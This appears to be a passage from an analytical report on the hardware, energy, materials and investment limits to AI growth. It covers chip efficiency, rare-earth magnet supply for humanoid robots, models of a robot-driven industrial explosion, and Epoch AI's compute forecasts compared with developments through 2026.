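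The claim about 2018 does not fit the price data. Epoch AI found that chips sold in early 2023 provided about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar, and those sold at the end of 2025 provided 1.4 × 10¹², a 2.5-fold rise, or about 40% a year. Bit-operations are operations multiplied by the number of bits in each, so a chip that doubled its speed by halving its precision would show no gain. Prices and profit margins also affect the figure, so it does not measure technical progress alone.

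Dan Fu, who leads work on GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied that developers use existing chips poorly. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that leading training runs achieve only about 20% of the chips' rated speed, and that running finished models often achieves less than 10%. Fu also pointed out that the models available in late 2025 did not yet reflect the newest chips, because they had been trained on older hardware.

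Fu's reply is a good reason to expect more computing from today's hardware, but it does not refute Dettmers' claim about the chips themselves. Raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would give a one-time fivefold gain. In practice the gain would be smaller, because some of the idle time comes from the memory delays that Dettmers describes. Dettmers returned to those delays when the two debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026).

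Events since then have favoured Fu, though not decisively. Nvidia's measurements of Vera Rubin show large gains for whole racks, but Dettmers expected such gains to continue during this period. Dettmers also gave AI scaling only one or two more years. Eleven months later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, scoring higher than an earlier trend predicted. They do not say how much of the improvement came from hardware.

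Dettmers has been too pessimistic about hardware before. In an online comment posted under a profile from his time as a doctoral student, he judged stacked memory almost uneconomic to produce because so much of it was defective. Memory makers sold $35 billion worth of high-bandwidth memory, a type of stacked memory, in 2025. He is more convincing when he argues that lower precision and specialised arithmetic units bring one-time gains. They cannot keep delivering improvements at their past rate, so future progress will depend more on moving data efficiently.

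### Reversible, analogue and optical computing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that erase information. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run each step backwards, and can recover much of the energy stored in its transistors and wires, instead of turning it into heat, if it charges them slowly. Running such a circuit at a tenth of the speed cuts the loss per operation to roughly a tenth, but the same output then needs about ten times as many circuits. Reversible chips would therefore save electricity but require more fabrication. Ho and colleagues excluded them because engineers would have to redesign circuits substantially to keep signals in step. The technology is still limited to small test chips.

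Analogue chips represent numbers as voltages or currents, and many do the arithmetic where the data is stored. Aifer and colleagues estimate that a multiplication takes only a handful of analogue components, compared with tens or hundreds of transistors in a digital chip. However, noise limits the precision of analogue chips. In 2023 IBM researchers reported up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule from a prototype that ran speech-recognition models, about four times the H100's rated 8-bit efficiency. Those models were far smaller than a modern language model.

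The efficiency gain for a complete system also depends on how much of the work an analogue chip can take over. If that work used a share x of the system's original energy, the total can fall by at most a factor of 1/(1 − x). If the share is 90%, even a chip that used no energy would cut the total by a factor of ten.

Optical computing uses light for arithmetic, but it has not yet shown an efficiency advantage. In 2025 the company Lightmatter reported a processor that performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts. That is 0.8 trillion operations per joule, a little over half the H100's rated figure. Light is much closer to practical use for moving data, because optical links lose little energy over distance. Wccftech reports that Nvidia's first network switch with built-in optical connections, installed at the cloud company Lambda, saves 3 kilowatts per rack.

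Chen and colleagues propose making AI training and use 1,000 times more efficient within ten years, which would mean doubling efficiency every year. They plan to do this through better models and software as well as new hardware. If chip efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, chips would become about 29 times more efficient over the decade, and the other changes would have to supply the remaining factor of 35.

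## Robots: parts, materials and the time to build more

More efficient chips make AI cheaper to run, but an AI system can do physical work only through machines. Robots have far more moving parts than processors do, and these parts wear out with use. Humanoid robots are still so few and so new that hardly any production goes to replacing them. Some researchers expect that robots will eventually build more robots, along with the factories and power stations that supply them. The growth of such a system would depend on how long it takes to copy itself and how soon it wears out.

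### What a humanoid robot contains

Most of a humanoid's moving parts are in its actuators, the units that drive its joints. A typical actuator combines an electric motor, a gear that trades speed for turning force, bearings that keep the moving parts in line, and a sensor that measures the joint's position. Some replace the rotary gear with a screw that converts the motor's rotation into a straight push or pull. The rest of the robot is mainly a metal and plastic frame, a battery, cameras and other sensors, and processors that control balance and movement.

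Humanoid robots developed so far average about 30 to 40 motors, and the number is rising, according to Adamas Intelligence's *What Boston Dynamics' Atlas reveals about the future of NdFeB magnet demand*. Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand* gives a figure above 40. Nearly all of these motors contain permanent magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron, which are very strong for their weight. Neodymium and the similar metal praseodymium provide the magnetism, and small additions of dysprosium or terbium preserve it at high temperatures. All four metals are rare earths, a group of 17 chemically similar elements.

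A humanoid contains 2 to 4.5 kg of these magnets, according to Alden's *The Robot Boom Has a Magnet Problem*. The range reflects two design approaches. Western companies tend to use small motors with high gear ratios. Chinese companies, which can buy magnets cheaply, tend to use larger motors with little gearing, which saves on precision gears.

The battery's mass depends on how long the robot has to work between charges. Binder (2026) assumes in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* that a working humanoid draws about 1 kilowatt. At that power, a lithium-ion pack that stores 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilogram would have to weigh 10 kg to last two hours. A bigger pack would last longer but make the robot heavier, so a robot that works all day has to recharge or swap packs.

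### Production in 2026

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two research firms' worldwide counts, 19,100 and just over 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped more than 30,000. IDC counted nearly 25,000 worldwide, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). The highest figure, more than 40,000 from China, comes from the head of another Chinese industry body, quoted in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026).

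Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a humanoid. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, had built about 18,000 by August, but that total excludes robots on wheels (Gasgoo, *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date*, 2026).

Production is growing fast by every count. IDC's figure was more than five times the previous year's, and IDC expects shipments to exceed 750,000 in 2030. If manufacturers ship about 50,000 in 2026, they would have to double output every year to reach that number. Many of the robots do not yet replace factory workers. AgiBot, the market leader, has more than 300 robots performing and leading tours at a Chinese theme park and 100 guiding shoppers in ASDA stores. It also has some inspecting tablet computers on a production line.

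### Rare earths for a million or a hundred million robots

Alden estimates the rare earths in a robot from the mass of its magnets and a US government table of magnet compositions. Robot makers do not disclose which magnets they use, so Alden assumes grades that tolerate 120°C to 150°C and a manufacturing method that halves the dysprosium. This gives 0.57 to 1.3 kg of neodymium and praseodymium per robot, about three-quarters of it neodymium, and 35 to 79 grams of dysprosium.

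The table uses the midpoint of each range. Alden puts 2024 sales at about 87,000 tonnes of neodymium and praseodymium and 2,700 tonnes of dysprosium.

| Material | One million robots a year | Share of 2024 sales | 100 million robots a year | Share of 2024 sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neodymium and praseodymium | 920 tonnes | 1.1% | 92,000 tonnes | 106% |
| Dysprosium | 57 tonnes | 2.1% | 5,700 tonnes | 210% |

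Terbium can replace dysprosium, with 1 gram of terbium replacing 2.5 grams of dysprosium. Counting terbium at that ratio raises the supply to 4,700 tonnes and lowers the dysprosium shares to 1.2% and 121%. A different magnet mass could change all of these figures by almost 40% in either direction, and choosing magnets one heat grade higher or lower could change the need for dysprosium by up to 50%.

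A million robots a year would therefore strain supply very little. Electric cars already use as much dysprosium and terbium as 26 million robots a year would, because car motors run hotter. A hundred million robots a year would need more magnet metal than the world now produces for all uses, and more than the increase in yearly demand of about 85,000 tonnes that the IEA's *Rare earth elements* projects between 2024 and 2050.

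*Rare Earths*, a US Geological Survey data sheet (Johnston, 2026), lists reserves of more than 85 million tonnes of rare-earth oxides, over 200 times the 390,000 tonnes mined in 2025, so ore is not the immediate obstacle. Dysprosium production is harder to expand than those totals suggest, because rare earths occur together in proportions fixed by the deposit. Binder estimates that getting more dysprosium means mining and processing 50 to 100 times its mass in rare earths, many of which have few buyers. Most dysprosium comes from clays in southern China and Myanmar, and those two countries mine about 83% of the world's dysprosium and terbium.

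Robot makers could use smaller amounts of rare earths if they accepted somewhat lower performance. Alden reports that motors with ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths, must be about 30% heavier to produce the same turning force. They would probably suit most large joints but not fingers. Motors without permanent magnets work well in cars but poorly in robots, because they need a continuous current to hold a joint still, which drains the battery and heats the motor. Western companies already use higher gear ratios, which allow smaller magnets. Hands contain only a modest share of a robot's magnets, so switching the larger joints to ferrite would save a good deal of neodymium even if the hands kept their current magnets.

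### China's share of magnet production

China made 94% of the world's sintered magnets in 2024, up from about half in 2005. Sintered magnets, made by pressing and heating metal powder, are the strongest kind. China also mined 60% of the rare earths used in magnets and refined 91%.

In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. Exports fell sharply, and the IEA reports that some carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere cut production or closed plants temporarily. China later granted licences and exports recovered, but dysprosium and terbium still cost about five times as much in Europe as in China in 2026, according to the IEA.

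In October 2025 China announced much wider controls, which covered five more elements and foreign products containing Chinese rare earths. It suspended them the following month for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension only until 10 January 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. The licences introduced in April 2025 remain compulsory, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), although Johnston says that some exporters now have general licences. China does not restrict exports of refined neodymium and praseodymium, the main magnet metals, so a robot maker abroad can buy them freely but depends on Chinese licences for most heat-resistant magnets.

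Ending this dependence would take more refining and magnet production as well as new mines. The IEA expects that by 2035 projects outside China could mine more than 50,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths a year but turn only about 18,000 tonnes into metal and magnets. That would be enough for about 18 million robots a year if no other industry used any. Few companies outside China make the equipment for refining and magnet production, and buyers can wait several years for it. The IEA estimates that meeting demand outside China from non-Chinese sources would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years. TSMC alone plans to invest about as much in 2026, so the equipment and expertise are probably harder to get than the money.

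### How robots wear

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, assumes a 12-year service life when it estimates how many industrial robots are in use. This is a convention, not a measured lifetime, and it applies to machines that are mostly bolted to the floor and repeat a few movements.

A humanoid has more joints that can fail than an industrial arm. If each of n actuators runs for an average of M hours before failing, and failures are independent, the robot averages M/n hours before one fails. With 40 actuators that each average 20,000 hours, a humanoid would have a joint failure every 500 hours, or about every three weeks of continuous work. A six-joint industrial arm with equally reliable actuators would run for about 3,300 hours. For a humanoid to average a year between joint failures, each actuator would have to average 350,000 hours, or 40 years.

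A robot can stay in service after such a failure if a technician or another robot replaces the actuator. Repairs can keep the frame, and often the magnets, in use after gears and bearings have worn out. Recycling could also supply magnets for new robots. The IEA estimates that recycling could reduce the need for newly mined magnet rare earths by up to 35% by 2050.

Batteries could need replacing more often than any other part. If a 10 kg pack runs for two hours per charge and lasts 1,000 charges, it provides 2,000 hours of work. That is about a year of human working hours, but only 12 weeks of continuous operation. A robot that worked around the clock for five years would use up about 22 packs, or 220 kg of batteries. Cells that tolerate more charges would reduce that total, and a robot that stays in one place can run from a cable.

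Even short-lived robots could be worth building. Binder assumes a mass-produced body costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour. Working continuously, it would do about $260,000 of work a year and repay its cost in six weeks. If it wore out after a year, a new body would cost about 11% of the value of that year's work. Current robots cannot do most human jobs, so these figures describe what a much more capable AI could do with similar hardware.

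### Forethought's industrial explosion

Today a company gains little from building more factories than it can staff. If robots could do all the physical work, part of each year's output could go into more robots and factories, which would raise the next year's output. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that this feedback could make physical production grow far faster than it ever has. It describes three stages.

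**AI-directed human labour.** AI systems capable of most office work would direct people in physical jobs. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better guidance would double each worker's output, better management would triple what firms produce, and people leaving office jobs would double the number of manual workers. Together these would multiply output by 12, which they round to 10. For worker output, they cite evidence that someone three standard deviations above average, better than nearly everyone, produces only 1.6 to 1.9 times the average in mostly manual jobs. This evidence covers the best workers using existing equipment. It does not show whether there would be enough machines, electricity and materials for everyone to work that way, and ten times the output would need far more of all three.

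**Autonomous robot factories.** Robots would then take over physical labour, including the work of making more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long the number of robots would take to double with today's physical technology:

- American manufacturers owned about $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value. At that rate they could reproduce their capital in about two years. Better direction by AI could make this two to four times faster.
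- Comparing a humanoid's cost with the wages of a productive worker suggests that it could pay for itself in about five months. Allowing for the other equipment that robots need raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheaper AI labour in robot production could bring it down again.

Both methods give about a year, with large uncertainties. By comparison, the last doubling of the world's robots took six years. Humanoid shipments have grown much faster than that in 2026, but from a tiny base and with human workers building them, so their growth is weak evidence of how fast robots could build more robots.

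**Nanotechnology.** Smaller machines can generally copy themselves faster, so very small machines would do much of the building in the last stage. Living things show that fast self-reproduction is physically possible. Some bacteria double in number in hours, fruit flies can do so in days, and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar treat flies and rats as the better guides because they have brains and can behave in complex ways. But rats need food that other organisms have made, and they cannot build industrial facilities such as steelworks.

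Growth would also speed up as production became cheaper. In the economy as a whole, costs have halved after about three doublings of the relevant measure of cumulative effort, and Davidson and Hadshar expect it to take between one and five doublings for robots. If it takes three, and the first three doublings take a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each. Continued indefinitely, this pattern would make output infinite within six years, so some physical limit must stop the acceleration before then.

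Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to set that limit. If robots ran on 100 watts each, like a human body, 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10¹⁴ of them. If each contained as much rare earth metal as a humanoid does today, they would need about 98 billion tonnes in total, more than 1,000 times known reserves. The human body works without scarce metals, so future robots might too, but such robots would be very different from anything factories can make now.

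### Adding wear

Wear slows this growth and can stop it completely. Suppose a self-reproducing system of mass K makes its own mass in T years, so that it produces K/T a year. If it lasts L years on average, with a constant share wearing out each year, it loses K/L a year. Its growth rate is then

1/T − 1/L,

and replacement takes a share T/L of its output. The time to double is ln 2 divided by the growth rate.

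| Time to make its own mass (T) | Doubling time, L = 5 | L = 10 | L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| 2 years | 2.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 4 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 3.5 years |
| 5 years | no growth | 6.9 years | 4.6 years |

Durability hardly matters when the system copies itself in a year, but it becomes decisive as the copying time T approaches the parts' lifetime L. If parts last five years on average, a system that takes four years to copy itself uses 80% of its output for replacements and doubles in about 14 years. If every part lasted exactly five years, fewer would fail while the system was young, and it would double in about 7.5 years. In either case, growth stops when copying takes five years.

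L should also be an average for the whole system. In Binder's American data, equipment loses 10–20% of its value each year and structures lose 2–4%, which correspond to average lives of roughly 5 to 10 years and 25 to 50 years. Some of that loss reflects obsolescence rather than physical wear, but machines with moving parts wear faster when they run around the clock. Binder finds that making wear proportional to output would lower the growth rate by about 2.5 percentage points if factories ran as in a wartime emergency, and by 9 points if they never stopped. These reductions are small compared with the growth rates in the two cases, around 80% and 130% a year.

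### Why T includes mines and power stations

A robot factory cannot double its output for long unless its suppliers also expand. Suppose robots and their factories could make their own mass in six months and last five years. Without counting suppliers, they would double in under five months. But if each tonne of robots and factories relied on 3 tonnes of mines, refineries and power stations, they would have to build 4 tonnes to copy the whole system. That would take two years, and the doubling time would rise to 2.3 years. Leaving out the suppliers would make growth look six times as fast.

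Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, includes suppliers by using American government tables that record what 398 industries buy from one another. If x is the list of each industry's yearly output, the fastest steady growth rate g satisfies

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x.

A is the amount of each product that industries use up per unit of output, such as the steel in a car. D is what they need to replace worn-out capital. B is the stock of equipment and buildings needed for each unit of yearly output. In the equation, everything the economy makes goes into one of these uses, with nothing left for people to consume.

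The table below shows how the result changes as Binder adds costs. The figures are for factories that run as they would in a wartime emergency, stopping only for necessities such as maintenance.

| Included in the model | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing to replace workers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and replacement of fossil fuels | 0.70 | 12 months |
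| Delays of 1 month for equipment and 6 for structures | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Some output for consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

Robots account for 1.4% of output in this economy before the later costs are added, compared with 19.5% for construction and 17.1% for machinery. Cheaper or longer-lasting robots would therefore speed up growth only slightly. Binder's estimates assume 2017 production methods. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* finds that methods better suited to rapid growth could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, before allowing for consumption.

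### Objections

These figures all depend on AI and robots being able to replace human workers throughout industry. Someone who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but offers very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder makes a similar distinction and describes the usual forecast of slow economic growth as an implicit prediction that full automation will not happen.

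Critics point to the time it takes to open mines and construct buildings. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, replies that Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and that even an average delay of two years for structures would leave a doubling time of about 17 months. Current waits for gas turbines and grid connections are much longer than two years. Much of that time is spent in a queue, which would shorten if turbine factories expanded, but expanding them is part of the construction needed. Binder accepts that the start would be slow because today's economy makes too few machine tools. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. The objection about delays is therefore more convincing for the first few years than for the growth rate afterwards.

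Energy limits growth more than metals do in Binder's model. Poorer metal ores reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year over the first few doublings. Doubling the world's capital stock, however, would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of oil, out of about 1,500 billion that companies could still recover, and a fivefold increase would take more than the recoverable total. An economy powered by solar panels and batteries, or by nuclear plants, could avoid this limit but would take around a year and a half to double at projected 2030 costs, even before counting construction delays.

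Another objection is that robots could not make every part they need. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* suggested that advanced chips might be the main bottleneck, since doubling their production every year with current technology could be difficult, but still expected fairly fast growth. Binder's tables cannot resolve this question because they average each industry's purchases in dollars, so a shortage of one machine or material, such as a lithography tool or a dysprosium magnet, is hidden in a much larger total.

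Binder's more general reply is that if one task in 20 resisted automation, workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. This works for tasks that most people can learn quickly, but much less well for specialised jobs in chipmaking or magnet production, where training takes years and the equipment is also scarce.

Governments could also forbid or slow the construction. Binder expects regulation to cause delays but doubts that it could stop growth everywhere, because a country that allowed robots would soon become much richer than one that did not. This argument assumes that an automated economy could start almost anywhere. Until other countries build their own refineries and magnet plants, a country that wanted to build millions of robots would need magnets from China, which could slow the work by withholding export licences.

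## Forecasts of how fast computing power can grow

Forecasts of computing power mostly start from the same recent trends but differ in what limits growth. Some estimate the limits set by electricity, chips or data. In others, investors stop paying first, or the time needed to build data centres and factories slows growth even if nothing runs out. Epoch AI produced most of the detailed public forecasts, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

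### Four ceilings on a training run in 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether training computation could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated how much power, how many chips and how much data one developer could obtain by then, and how far communication delays would limit a single run. It then calculated the largest training run that each estimate would allow.

| Possible limit | Estimated supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
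|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay | not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Such a run would exceed GPT-4's training compute by about as much as GPT-4's exceeded that of GPT-2, a 2019 model that wrote only rudimentary text. Epoch AI expected electric power to become the tightest limit, followed by chips.

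The power forecast starts from Meta's Llama 3 training run, which took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and needed 27 megawatts, including cooling and supporting equipment. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

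To estimate the supply, the researchers assumed that American data centres would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030 and that other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and used 80% of its share for one run, that run could draw about 8 GW.

The data estimate counts tokens, which are words or parts of words. The indexed web held about 500 trillion words, and Epoch AI expected images, video and audio to roughly triple the data available for training. Text written by AI models could add more.

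Communication delay limits training because a model's layers have to run in sequence, and each update to the model has to finish before the next begins. Developers can shorten training by processing more data in each update, but beyond a certain amount, extra data helps less and less. Larger models therefore need more updates in sequence, and adding chips cannot remove the time signals take to travel between them. The limit set by this delay was well above the others.

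### Investment as the main uncertainty

Epoch AI's next major forecast, *AI in 2030* (2025), puts less weight on physical ceilings and extrapolates current trends unless there is a clear reason for them to end. It forecasts that the largest training run in 2030 will use about 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 1,000 times as much as the largest in 2025. The machines for that run would cost about $200 billion and draw about 10 GW.

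Investment is the key uncertainty in the forecast. Epoch AI found that the cost of the largest AI clusters had grown 1.9-fold a year, while AI developers' revenue had roughly tripled each year. If revenue kept growing at that rate, it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030 and could justify the expense. Companies had already planned and priced the next clusters, suggesting they would keep investing until at least 2028.

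By then, the 2024 assumption that training runs would grow longer had weakened. Runs seemed to have settled at around two months, because a developer who trains for too long risks being overtaken by a rival who starts later with better methods. Without longer runs, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 17 GW instead of 6 GW. But chips have improved faster than Epoch AI assumed in 2024. If their efficiency rose 40% a year instead of 28%, the same run would need about 9 GW.

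The 2025 report also expected the world's total AI computing capacity to grow 2.3-fold a year, about half as fast as training computation. Epoch AI thought training could grow faster than capacity because a leading training run used only about 2.5% of the total. If training computation grew 4.5-fold a year, a single run would need all of the world's AI chips after about five and a half years, around the start of 2031. Training would have to slow before then because developers also need chips to serve customers.

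The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international group of experts, also judged that energy would probably not stop growth this decade, depending on investment and policy. It expected the largest training runs of 2030 to need 1 to 5 GW. Epoch AI and EPRI later reached the same conclusion, although they put the need at 4 to 16 GW.

### The lead-time argument

In another 2025 analysis, Epoch AI argued that growth would probably slow soon even without a firm ceiling. The argument has three steps.

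Investors do not know how much money more powerful AI will earn, so they are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. They will probably expand in smaller steps and check the returns from each before paying for the next. Each step takes longer than the last, because larger projects take longer to build and investors have to wait longer for the returns.

Epoch AI estimated how lead times rise with the amount a developer invests in computing:

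| Main constraint | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

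Going from $30 million to $300 billion adds four to five years to the wait, or about one year for each of the four tenfold increases.

The estimate for a new factory includes planning and permits, which can add years to construction. American chip factories built between 2010 and 2020 took about two and a half years to complete, and TSMC's Arizona factory was expected to take about three. Upgrading an existing factory is faster, but ASML's machines took 12 to 18 months to arrive, and the factory then had to install them and raise its yield.

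When Epoch AI made its forecast, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing hardware, and the amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI calculated that longer lead times would delay this until around 2035.

The five-year delay depends on investors waiting for results. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes slightly more than five rounds of 2.2-fold growth. About three rounds make a tenfold increase, so each round adds about four months to the lead time. If investors wait for each round to finish, the extra waits are roughly 4, 8, 12, 16 and 21 months, or about five years in total. If they order the later rounds in advance, the waits overlap and the total delay is less than two years.

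### Can developers shorten the wait?

Epoch AI raised several objections to its own argument. Better tests of AI systems might let investors predict returns without waiting for a finished product. Companies could also apply for permits before they have funding, and a government could pay for a crash programme. Epoch AI thought it plausible that lead times would rise by only four months for each tenfold increase. In the calculation above, this smaller rise would cut the delay from five years to less than two, and the trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2032.

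The best-known example of fast data-centre construction is xAI's Colossus, which housed more than 100,000 H100 chips and took 122 days to build, when similar projects usually took one to two years. But xAI filled it with chips that existing factories could already make, so the project provides little evidence of how quickly the industry could build new chip factories.

Planned construction times for other large sites vary widely. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, planned to expand its campus in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 GW within two years of breaking ground. Meta expected its Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 GW, to take four or five years. A large site can open one building at a time, so its operator can start earning money from the first chips before the last building is finished.

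The table's final row is less convincing, because AI companies can outbid phone companies for logic wafers instead of waiting for a new factory. The table is too optimistic about memory, because AI designers depend on new memory factories long before any single developer invests $300 billion.

### How GATE represents the cost of expanding quickly

GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI released in 2025, puts no fixed limit on how much hardware the world can build in a year. Instead, each unit of computing power costs more when the world tries to add a lot at once. The model then calculates how much a society should invest in AI to get the most benefit from consumption over time. *GATE* (2025), the paper that describes it, uses a formula that can be rearranged to give the average cost of new hardware relative to its ordinary price:

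((1 + a·x)^χ − 1) / (χ·a·x).

Here x is the computing power added per year divided by the existing stock, a sets how strongly costs respond to fast growth, and χ sets how steeply they rise. The paper covers values of χ above 2, so total cost rises faster than quadratically with the pace of expansion. The table illustrates this with a = 1 and χ = 3.

| Computing power added per year, relative to the stock | Average cost relative to ordinary price |
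|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 100% | 2.3 times |
| 200% | 4.3 times |
| 1,000% | 44 times |

GATE assumes that 30% of the stock of computing hardware wears out or becomes obsolete each year. If production grew 2.5-fold annually, about a quarter of output would go to replacing old chips, compared with 1% if every chip lasted exactly five years. The evidence suggests that processors last longer than GATE assumes, so the model probably overstates how much output replacement would take.

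It also includes a limit on waste heat, so usable computing power levels off near 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year. The most efficient possible chips of the present kind could do that much with 1% of the sunlight reaching Earth. This limit is more than 100 million times the capacity of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025, but growth of 2.5-fold a year would reach it in about 21 years.

### Why GATE recommended $25 trillion

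Despite these costs, GATE's default settings called for $25 trillion of investment in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, attribute this largely to the value of human work. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and the model assumes that enough computing power will eventually automate every task. If AI could capture all of that value, bringing full automation forward by six months would justify spending $25 trillion.

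Potlogea and Ho tested whether less favourable assumptions would bring recommended investment closer to actual spending. They first assumed that AI developers captured only a small part of the benefits of their research, which barely changed the result. They then added a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks. Recommended investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above actual spending. Potlogea and Ho were not sure why the gap was so large, but suggested that investors might expect regulation or heavy taxes, or might doubt that AI could take over physical work cheaply.

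They also thought GATE's forecast of 23% economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. In its announcement of *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI advises against treating the results as precise predictions, partly because the model assumes that AI can replace physical workers without robots or other new equipment.

GATE also overstates how much buyers can speed up supply by paying more. New memory factories take years to build at any price, so several trillion dollars of extra orders in 2025 would mainly have raised prices. The lead-time argument treats these delays more realistically, but GATE is more useful for showing why companies might keep investing heavily even when hardware is scarce and expensive.

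### The forecasts against events to late 2026

Training computation has so far grown about as fast as the 2024 forecast projected. Growing from Llama 3's 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2024 to 2 × 10²⁹ in mid-2030 would require about 4.1-fold growth a year, which would reach about 10²⁷ FLOP in autumn 2026. The highest published estimate, for GPT-6 Astra, is 9.4 × 10²⁶. But growth has slowed recently, and the record has less than doubled since xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Many leading models have no published estimate, so a larger training run may already have taken place.

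Power for AI has grown much faster than the 2024 study assumed. The study forecast that about 30 GW would be available for AI in the United States by 2030, but AI data centres worldwide had already reached about 30 GW by the end of 2025. Its central estimate that one developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents for training in 2030 also looks cautious. That would be about an eighth of the total stock if the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, from about 20 million at the end of 2025 to nearly 800 million at the end of 2029.

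The 2025 forecast that total capacity would grow 2.3-fold a year has proved too low so far, since the stock roughly tripled in 2025.

Investment has also held up. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected that the largest technology companies would spend $155.1 billion on capital projects in the first quarter, and they spent $156.1 billion. Bogaart and colleagues reported a projection of more than $1 trillion for 2027. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes, using Anthropic as a test case, that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for leading developers. However, the companies that build most of the data centres have less room to increase spending. In June, Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

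The assumption that supply would keep up with ordinary use has proved least accurate. *AI in 2030* dismissed the concern that a lack of computing power would hold back widespread adoption. But Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic could not expand its server capacity fast enough and that paying customers faced usage limits and outages. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the number of tokens the world's hardware could produce was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. The forecasts had mostly addressed whether one developer could assemble enough hardware for one huge training run, which can remain possible while everyone else is short of chips.

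The 2024 study forecast that power would be the tightest limit, but chips have also been scarce, so the evidence does not clearly support its ranking of the limits.

### Has the lead-time slowdown begun?

Contrary to the lead-time argument, the leading developers have not slowed their spending. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic's spending has grown fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Both companies' spending is growing faster than 2.2-fold a year, the rate from which Epoch AI expected growth to slow.

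One reason is that investors have not waited for the results of each round. Axios notes that AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know how much demand they will have. Another is that developers can rent hardware that others have already built. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. Such a deal gives one developer more computing power without adding to the world's total. Rents have also risen, so some of the extra spending buys no extra computing power.

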